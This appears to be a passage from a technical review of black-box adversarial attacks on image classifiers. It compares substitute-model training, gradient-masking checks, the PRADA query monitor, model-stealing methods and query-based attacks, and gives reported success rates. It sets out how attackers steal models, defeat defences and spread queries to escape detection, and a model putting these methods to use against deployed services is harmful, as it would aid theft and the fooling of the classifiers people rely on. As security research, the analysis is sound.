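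The low rate of 1.31% in the 2017 test may therefore reflect the substitute as much as the defence. The undefended networks here had learned from the full MNIST training set, and a substitute grown from a small seed set may have been a poorer source of adversarial examples. The targets also differed in design. Training at 0.3 still helped, since without it the best transferred attack fooled network A 61.5% of the time and network C 59.4%. The advice to train on larger changes was sound, but preventing masking also depends on how close the attack used in training comes to the worst permitted change.

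The researchers found the same effect on ImageNet. An undefended Inception v3 network misclassified 69.6% of the adversarial images made on it and at most 43.8% of those transferred from other networks. After one-step adversarial training, the order reversed, and the network misclassified 26.6% of the images made on it and up to 36.3% of the transferred ones. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the direct attack's success rate to 64.8%. The trained network's gradients were on average larger than the undefended network's, so masking can come from steep gradients that point the wrong way as well as from flat ones like those in the one-pixel example.

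They added adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data, since the model being trained cannot distort those networks' gradients. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% with ordinary adversarial training to 33.4% with the most varied mixture. Errors on unaltered photographs rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. This training did not stop iterative attacks by someone with full access to the model, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's labels.

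MNIST may also make defences look better than they are. On average, over 80% of an image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image, a change of up to 0.3 can affect only that 6%, or about 47 pixels. In the earlier linear example, with an average weight of 0.05, those pixels could move the score by about 2.4, compared with 11.8 without rounding. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding alone limited a standard network's error rate to 11.4% under an iterative attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

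Rounding masks gradients because its slope is zero almost everywhere, but here it also gives real protection. That protection is narrow, since accuracy fell to 65% when the researchers rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running the iterative attack.

### Transfer as a test for masking

These results gave researchers a simple check on new defences. Someone with full access to a model can also attack it through a substitute, so the best attack with full access must be at least as good as the best one without it. If a transferred attack does better than a direct one, the direct attack is missing some adversarial examples, and masked gradients are a likely reason.

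*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this among several warning signs, along with a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly.

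Athalye and colleagues mostly broke these defences without substitutes. Some of the defences cleaned up or rounded an image before classifying it, which leaves no usable derivative. The attackers ran the cleaning step as normal to get the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough to follow over many small steps. For defences that transform images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One defence they tested, adversarial training against an iterative attack, showed no sign of masking gradients. It kept a network 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range.

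*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made this comparison routine advice. It tells researchers to build a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, craft examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, and check that these succeed less often than direct attacks. It also advises against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone or testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. The 2017 experiments on adversarial training did both, so the rates of 0.91% and 1.31% probably show the defence at close to its best.

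A transferred attack that succeeds exposes a weakness, but a failed one doesn't show that the defence works, because the substitute model may have been poor.

### Stronger attacks on masked models

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) show in *Stochastic Substitute Training* that such a failure can be misleading. They compared the Jacobian-based attack with their own method on four defended models. For the Jacobian-based attack, they used the CleverHans library with 150 seeds, six rounds and $\lambda = 0.1$.

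Their attacker sees the target's logits, the raw class scores that the target converts into probabilities. The attacker adds varying amounts of random noise to the images it plans to make adversarial, records the target's scores for the noisy copies, and trains a substitute to reproduce them. These scores show how the target's output changes around each image.

Random feature nullification deletes a random half of the pixels. Thermometer encoding converts each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones. SafetyNet adds a second classifier to detect unusual activity inside the original one. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest match an image generator can produce, and rejects the image if the match is poor.

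| Defence | Jacobian-based substitute | Substitute trained on noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification | 47% | 94% |
| Thermometer encoding | 1% to 69%, depending on $\epsilon$ | 100% |
| SafetyNet | 0% | 98% |
| Defense-GAN | 0% to 7%, depending on $\epsilon$ | 80% |

A defender who had tested SafetyNet only with the older Jacobian-based attack would have seen no successes. Against thermometer encoding, that attack reached a 69% success rate only by changing the images so much that Hashemi and colleagues found them hard to recognise. The newer attack's changes were on average less than a quarter as large, measured by Euclidean distance.

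The two attacks differ in almost every other respect, so the comparison does not show that noisy copies are better queries than Jacobian-based ones. The older attack used only labels and changed each image in a single step, while the newer one used full scores, made many small steps and checked its progress against the target up to 900 times per image in some tests. For random feature nullification, the newer attack also trained on the target's scores for 70,000 noisy images. The thermometer model had also been adversarially trained, so some of its resistance to the older attack may have been real.

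The Defense-GAN result is odd because the target's answers were apparently less useful for training the substitute than the correct labels. The 80% comes from only 15 images, because the defence is slow to query. In a second attempt, the researchers trained the substitute on the correct labels without querying the target during training, though they still checked each image against the target while altering it. This attack succeeded on all 100 images they tried. They attribute the difference to the generator, which removes most of the added noise, so the target's scores for the noisy copies reveal little.

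### Watching the queries

A host can try to detect an attack while the attacker is still training the substitute, or later, when the adversarial images arrive. The two detectors in Hashemi's study work at the later stage and did well against the Jacobian-based attack. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, 92 of 100 altered digits fooled the classifier behind Defense-GAN, but the detector rejected every one.

A host can detect substitute training only while it is under way, because the attacker needs no more labels once the substitute is ready. In the smallest attack on Amazon, the host would have had 800 queries in which to detect the training. The first 100 were ordinary digits, and 400 came in the last round.

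Papernot and colleagues argue that hosts would find their attack no easier to detect than other adversarial attacks, because several colluding users could split the queries between them. They give no experimental evidence for this and tested no detector. They also suggest that a defender can force an attacker to make more queries by using models with more inputs or greater complexity, which is consistent with the tens of thousands of labels they needed for traffic signs.

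Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) report that their monitor, PRADA, detected every earlier model-copying attack they tested, with no false alarms. PRADA examines the distances between the inputs that a customer submits. In honest use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Augmented images depart from it because the augmentation rule moves every pixel by the same fixed step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each new MNIST image lies exactly $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the image it came from, before clipping, whereas the distances between different people's handwritten digits would vary.

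This is good evidence against the claim that the attack is inherently hard to notice. It doesn't settle the argument about collusion, because PRADA analyses each account's queries separately. The absence of false alarms also applies only to the honest traffic in the tests. A commercial host may have far more customers, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, PRADA would wrongly flag 100 out of 100,000.

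*D-ADD* (2025) accepts that PRADA works against Jacobian-based augmentation but considers it unsuitable as a general defence against model copying, because other attacks do not produce the same pattern in the distances between queries. The paper proposes a rival defence, which is a reason to stress PRADA's weaknesses, but it supports the criticism with its own tests. It also questions the practice of distorting the returned probabilities without changing the most probable class. This offers almost no protection against an attacker who uses only the labels, as Papernot's group did from the start.

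## How the method fares on harder images and against later attacks

The classifiers attacked in the original experiments took images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers counted any wrong label as a success. Later comparisons used similar images but also counted targeted errors, where the classifier has to give one particular wrong label. The evidence on full-sized photographs comes almost entirely from other kinds of attack.

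### Repeating the attack on new digit classifiers

Juuti and colleagues tested the Jacobian-based method before building their query monitor, PRADA. Their targets were convolutional networks that they trained on MNIST to about 98% accuracy. They started each substitute from 100 seed images and ran ten rounds of augmentation instead of six, so each substitute learned from 102,400 labels.

They then altered the seed images by up to 64/255 per pixel, about a quarter of the brightness range. For the targeted tests, they made nine versions of each digit, one for each wrong answer. The table shows how often the altered images fooled the target.

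| Way of altering the image | Any wrong digit | The chosen wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of the same size | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| Eleven small gradient steps | 57.4% | 12.2% |
| Eleven small steps with momentum | 40.6% | 17.0% |

The first row shows the effect of noise alone, a control that the experiments on Amazon, Google and MetaMind lacked. Noise caused few errors here, so most of the attack's success came from the substitute's gradients. The fast-gradient result is close to the 22.35% that Papernot's group got on their own MNIST network with almost the same $\epsilon$.

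The small-step methods recompute the substitute's gradient after each step, and momentum adds in the gradients from earlier steps. Small steps more than doubled the rate of untargeted errors with no extra training queries. The substitutes in the original experiments may therefore have been able to fool deep networks more often than the results showed. This also makes small steps a less likely reason for Li and colleagues' poor results against generative classifiers.

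Targeted errors were much rarer. Even with momentum, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong digit would have failed about five times out of six.

The setup favoured the attacker because the substitute had the same architecture as the target and the altered images were the seed images used to train the substitute. In the original experiments on hosted models, the attacker altered all 10,000 test images and did not know the target's design.

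### Longer training and a different step

Papernot's group trained each substitute for ten passes through the data per round, with a fixed learning rate. Juuti and colleagues tried between 10 and 320 passes and a range of learning rates. To choose among these settings, they divided the labelled seeds into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

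With the same 100 labelled digits and no synthetic queries, tuned training raised agreement with the target from 40.0% to 82.9%. Agreement is measured by an F-score averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The better of the two MetaMind substitutes needed 1,600 labels to classify about 80% of digits correctly. The targets and measures differ, but the result supports the suspicion that much of the improvement over successive rounds came from extra training.

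The synthetic queries still helped the substitute produce adversarial examples. The next table shows separately the changes that Juuti and colleagues made to the method. Every version used about 102,400 labels without probabilities and altered the final images in small steps, with an $\epsilon$ of 64/255.

| Version of the attack on MNIST | Any wrong digit | The chosen wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
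| Original training and Jacobian-based queries | 56.2% | 10.6% |
| Tuned training, same kind of query | 77.0% | 28.3% |
| Tuned training, steps towards a random class | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| As above, with a larger augmentation step | 87.7% | 39.3% |

Tuned training accounts for about 21 of the 31.5 points gained on untargeted errors and 18 of the 29 gained on targeted ones. The rest comes from the new step rule and the larger step.

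The new rule picks a wrong class $c$ at random and moves the image so as to lower the substitute's loss for that class:

$$x' = x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x), c)\big).$$

In the best version, the attacker takes this step in several small parts, recomputing the gradient each time. The attacker can also make several new images from one old image by choosing different classes. Juuti and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a network of two inputs and three classes. In their account, successive images made under the older rule soon overlapped and gave the attacker no new information, whereas steps towards random classes spread the images out.

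However, their formula for the older rule adds the sign of the gradient of the substitute's loss, which reverses the published step. If their program follows this formula, the "original" method in these tests always used the minus sign and moved images towards the substitute's boundary. They also left out the alternating sign. The comparison is therefore a good test of tuned training but not quite of the published augmentation rule.

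The choice of queries affected the results. Juuti and colleagues also tried making new images by randomly changing brightness. With tuned training and the same number of labels, untargeted errors fell from 77.0% to 27.0% and targeted errors from 28.3% to 6.4%. The substitute trained on the 100 seeds alone had already caused 6.5% targeted errors, so the hundred thousand extra brightness queries brought no measurable improvement in targeted attacks.

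This is the clearest evidence that gradients help in choosing queries, but the comparison is a weak one because making a digit slightly brighter or darker is unlikely to change the target's answer. Real digits were far more efficient than synthetic ones. A tuned substitute trained on 500 labelled digits reached 93% agreement, while the original method needed 102,400 labels to reach 95.1%. With the same 500 digits, untargeted attacks caused errors 48% of the time.

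### Targets with more layers

The kind of model also makes a large difference, even on the same images. Juuti and colleagues trained MNIST targets with one to five layers and attacked each with substitutes of all five designs. They used seven rounds, or 12,800 labels, and trained each substitute with the target's settings. The one-layer design is a softmax regression, like the model Amazon probably used.

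The table gives the rate of untargeted errors at $\epsilon = 64/255$. The paper lists the losses from a mismatched design as percentages of the matched result, so the last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

| Layers in the target | Substitute of the same design | One-layer substitute | Five-layer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 61% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 19% | 25% |
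| 3 | 78.4% | 12% | 37% |
| 4 | 36.3% | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 5% | 15.5% |

The attack fooled the one-layer target almost every time and the five-layer target less than one time in six. The 96.19% result against Amazon now looks like what to expect when the substitute and the target are both softmax regressions, so it provides little evidence about deep networks.

In the one-layer column, a softmax regression did hardly better against the four-layer target than random noise, which achieved 7.5% on a network of that design. This supports the earlier suspicion that a logistic-regression substitute would have done badly against MetaMind.

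In 19 of the 20 pairs where the substitute and target had different designs, attacks transferred worse than with a matching design. This test was broader than the earlier one, in which nine substitutes all attacked a single target. On ordinary digits, however, a substitute with more layers than the target usually copied its labels at least as well as one of the same design. An attacker who judges substitutes by agreement alone could therefore choose one whose attacks transfer less well.

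### Traffic signs and the trouble with seeds

The original method copied a classifier of German traffic signs very poorly. Juuti and colleagues started with ten photographs of each of the 43 types of sign and ended with about 110,000 labels from the target. Agreement between the substitute and the target reached only 16.9%, compared with 47.6% for the attack of their own that transferred best. The target gave the attacker's chosen label to 41.1% of the adversarial images made with the original method and 84.8% of those made with theirs.

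Papernot's group had reported 71.42% accuracy for their larger traffic-sign substitutes, but they had more seeds and an easier test than Juuti and colleagues. The traffic-sign collection contains runs of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. Juuti and colleagues excluded from the test set any physical sign that the attacker had a photograph of, and they point out that the earlier experiment did not. A substitute could score well on the earlier test partly by recognising signs it had already seen.

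Untargeted errors were so easy to cause on these targets that only the targeted success rates show how much a better substitute helps. Tuned substitutes trained on five labelled photographs per class, with no synthetic images, fooled the target 91% of the time. With 110,000 labels, the rate was 100% under every gradient-based rule.

The substitute that agreed most often with the target model was not always the best source of adversarial examples. On traffic signs, the substitute trained with random colour changes had the highest agreement, 62.5%, but its adversarial examples caused only 27.5% targeted errors. The attack that caused 84.8% targeted errors used a substitute that agreed with the target on fewer signs.

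### Ordinary photographs as queries

The Jacobian rule was designed for an attacker who has very few realistic images. However, an attacker can find plenty of photographs on the internet, and the images sent to a digit classifier don't have to show digits.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that an attacker can copy a target model surprisingly well by querying it with photographs from an unrelated collection and training a new model on the probabilities the target returns. The attacker does not know what data trained the target or even what its classes mean. The researchers copied an image-analysis service to a reasonable standard for about $30.

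They criticise the earlier work of Papernot's group for assuming that the attacker knows the distribution of the target's data and has some of that data. The criticism is fair, but their own method needs full probabilities and a large pool of images, and it is meant to produce a copy that does the target's job.

According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli and colleagues retested the method and found that it worked well provided that both the target and the copy started from networks already trained on other images. Juuti and colleagues make the same point about the attacks on harder image collections that came after their own. Two networks that start from the same or similar parameters have much in common before the first query.

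*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) assumes access closer to what Papernot's attacker had. The target returns only labels, and the attacker has no images of the kind the target was trained on, only 120,000 unlabelled photographs reduced to a small size. The attacker sends the target a random selection of these, trains a copy on the labels it returns, and uses the copy to choose which photographs to send next.

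Researchers compared several ways for an attacker to choose which photographs to send to the target model for labelling. One picks the photographs about which the attacker's copy of the model is least certain. Another picks photographs whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of photographs already labelled, to avoid redundant queries. A third calculates how much each photograph would have to change for the copy to classify it differently, and picks those needing the least change. Like Papernot's method, the third uses gradients, but only to choose among real photographs, so the attacker never sends an altered image during training.

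The table gives the agreement between copy and target on ordinary test images. All the copies had the target's architecture.

| Target | 100,000 noise images | 10,000 random photographs | 10,000 chosen photographs | 30,000 chosen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20.56% | 91.64% | 95.80% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62% | 63.75% | 64.20% | 78.36% |
| Traffic signs | 45.53% | 67.72% | 72.71% | 86.71% |

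The copy learned to classify digits from photographs of everyday things, none of which were digits. Choosing the photographs carefully improved results by up to five points at 10,000 queries, though this figure comes from the best of several strategies and so slightly overstates the benefit. Switching from noise to real photographs helped far more.

For traffic signs, an attacker who queried with 10,000 photographs and had no seeds got much higher agreement than Juuti's group got from 110,000 labels with Jacobian-based queries. The experiments used different targets and measures, so the exact gap means little, but it is wide.

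Using probabilities would have reduced the number of queries even further. With 10,000 queries and full probabilities, agreement was 98.61% on digits, 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and 86.90% on traffic signs, about the same as with 30,000 queries and labels alone. Juuti's group had found that probabilities barely improved agreement when the queries were real digits or signs. Perhaps they help more with unrelated images because a boat can look faintly like both a 4 and a 9, and the probabilities record both resemblances while a label records only one.

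Agreement between a copy and its target is only an indirect measure of how well the copy helps an attacker fool the target. But Pal and colleagues report that adversarial examples made on their copies transferred better than those from Papernot's attack, and that the PRADA monitor did not detect their queries because these were ordinary images.

### Asking the target about each image

Some later attackers do without a substitute and work directly on the image they want to alter. The ZOO attack of 2017, named after "zeroth order optimization", needs the target's probabilities. As Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, explain, it measures the gradient one input component at a time, as described earlier, but with a small change $h$ in both directions:

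$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to component $i$ alone, and $f$ measures how far the log-probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most probable other class.

A full gradient takes two queries per component, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit, so the 6,400 labels used against MetaMind would be enough for four gradients. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so one gradient would take 301,056 queries. ZOO therefore updates randomly chosen components rather than measuring all of them, and can search for a coarser pattern with fewer components.

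In 2018, Andrew Ilyas, who later led the work on non-robust features, and his colleagues found a cheaper estimate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, set out the method. The attacker makes $n$ noisy copies of the image, gets a score $F$ for each, and averages the noise patterns, giving more weight to the ones that raised the score:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x + \sigma \delta_i).$$

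Each $\delta_i$ is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If the score is roughly linear near the image, then $F(x + \sigma\delta) \approx F(x) + \sigma\,\delta^\top g$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The attacker uses the patterns in pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so the constant $F(x)$ cancels. This leaves the average of $\delta\,(\delta^\top g)$, which approaches $g$ as $n$ grows because the components of the noise are independent.

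With 50 noisy copies, one estimate takes 50 queries, however large the photograph is. The estimate is crude and the attacker needs many steps, but adding pixels no longer automatically increases the number of queries.

Ilyas's group tested the attack when the number of queries was capped, when the classifier returned scores for only the few most probable classes, and when it returned class names without scores. In the last two settings, the attacker starts with an image of the chosen wrong class and gradually moves it towards the original, as label-only attacks usually do. Bhambri and colleagues report success rates of at least 90% in all three settings on the photograph classifier Inception v3. The group also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service.

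These were targeted attacks on large images, so they go well beyond those in the 2016 and 2017 papers, but the numbers of queries are not comparable. The best label-only attack in the survey by Suya and colleagues succeeded only 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, so a 90% success rate without scores probably took many more queries per photograph.

Another group turned labels into something that an attacker can measure smoothly. Their method, Opt-Attack, fixes a direction $\theta$ and asks how far the image $x_0$ must move that way before its label changes:

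$$g(\theta) = \min_{t > 0}\; t \quad\text{such that}\quad f\!\left(x_0 + t\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right) \neq y_0,$$

where $f$ is now the target's label and $y_0$ the original one. A label jumps from one class to another, but this distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The attacker finds the distance by repeated halving, turns the direction slightly, measures again, and keeps turning whichever way shortens the distance. If each measurement takes about ten queries, testing one small turn costs about twenty.

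Direct attacks let the attacker check whether an altered image fools the classifier before using it, and they have no training stage that can fail. However, they need new queries for every new image. Training the substitute for MetaMind's classifier took 6,400 queries, less than one for each of the 10,000 digits the researchers altered. Using that many queries for a single difficult image would have been inefficient.

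The published experiments don't include Jacobian-based training on photographs as large as those in the Inception test. Few people would want to try it, probably because an attacker who started with ten seed images for each of 1,000 classes and doubled the set six times would need 640,000 labels. The labels would cost only $64 at Amazon's old price, but the host would have plenty of time to notice the queries.

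### Substitutes that need no queries

An attacker may not need the target's labels if other people have already trained models for the same task. Liu and colleagues proposed an attack in 2017 that uses several such models together. The attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, F_{i,t}(x')\right) + c\; d(x, x'),$$

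where $F_{i,t}$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $t$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original, and a smaller $c$ allows a larger change. An image that fools all $k$ models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

The main purpose was to make targeted errors transfer more readily.

Hashemi and colleagues compared this attack with the Jacobian-based one on the four defended classifiers described earlier. The ensemble consisted of four undefended networks. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average size of the change to each image, measured as straight-line distance. The rows use the published settings where the two attacks' changes were closest in size, or where the ensemble's were smaller.

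| Defended target | Jacobian-based substitute | Ensemble of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification (MNIST) | 47% (5.15) | 84% (3.52) |
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 14% (5.12) | 25% (5.11) |
| SafetyNet (MNIST) | 0% | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | 7% (6.25) | 18% (6.33) |

The ensemble beat the substitute every time without using any training labels from the target. But the comparison was very uneven, because the ensemble's four models were trained on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set with correct labels, while the substitute's training started from 150 seed images. An attacker with only a small seed set could not have built the ensemble.

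The ensemble attack also took 300 gradient steps for each image, while the older attack took one. Juuti's group had more than doubled untargeted errors just by going from one step to eleven, so the extra steps alone could explain much of the gap. Running the same small-step attack on both sets of models would have shown how much the ensemble itself contributed.

The comparison still describes a realistic choice for ordinary digits or photographs, because labelled digits and trained photograph classifiers are freely available. Zhang and colleagues consider transfer attacks easier to carry out than attacks that query repeatedly, because real services do not allow too many queries. Researchers have since improved transfer by adding momentum, by resizing or otherwise transforming the image during the attack, and by changing the loss. These improvements would all work just as well on a substitute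 trained from labels.

### What is still useful

Training a local model on the target's answers has outlasted the Papernot group's method of choosing queries. Juuti's, Pal's and Orekondy's attacks all train such a model, with better training or better images. The transfer step has become even more widely useful, since it works with any available model that does the same task.

The augmentation rule has fared worst. It is now used mainly as a baseline in experiments, and Hashemi and colleagues note that many researchers have used the attack to argue that a new defence is robust. In 2025, *D-ADD* classed it as an aid to making adversarial examples and treated it separately from model stealing, partly because the resulting copies had low accuracy. That judgement is too harsh for digits, where the original method reached 95.1% agreement with enough queries, but it is right for traffic signs,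 where the Jacobian-based substitute agreed with the target only 39.6% of the time even with tuned training.

The best attack depends on what the attacker has. With a collection of unrelated photographs, an attacker can train a closer copy of the target from its labels alone. Access to the target's probabilities makes direct attacks on single images practical, and in Pal's tests it cut the number of training queries by about two thirds. An attacker with labelled public data for the same task may not need any training queries.

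The remaining case is the one Papernot's group designed the method for, in which the target returns only labels, the attacker has a few dozen realistic inputs, and nothing similar is publicly available. Even there, an attacker would do better to train the substitute for longer, move the synthetic inputs towards random classes and alter the final images gradually. It is unclear whether this would fool a commercial service today, because Juuti's and Hashemi's groups ran their comparisons on small classifiers in their own laboratories, and the multimodal models that companies now host are much larger and do far more than classify digits.
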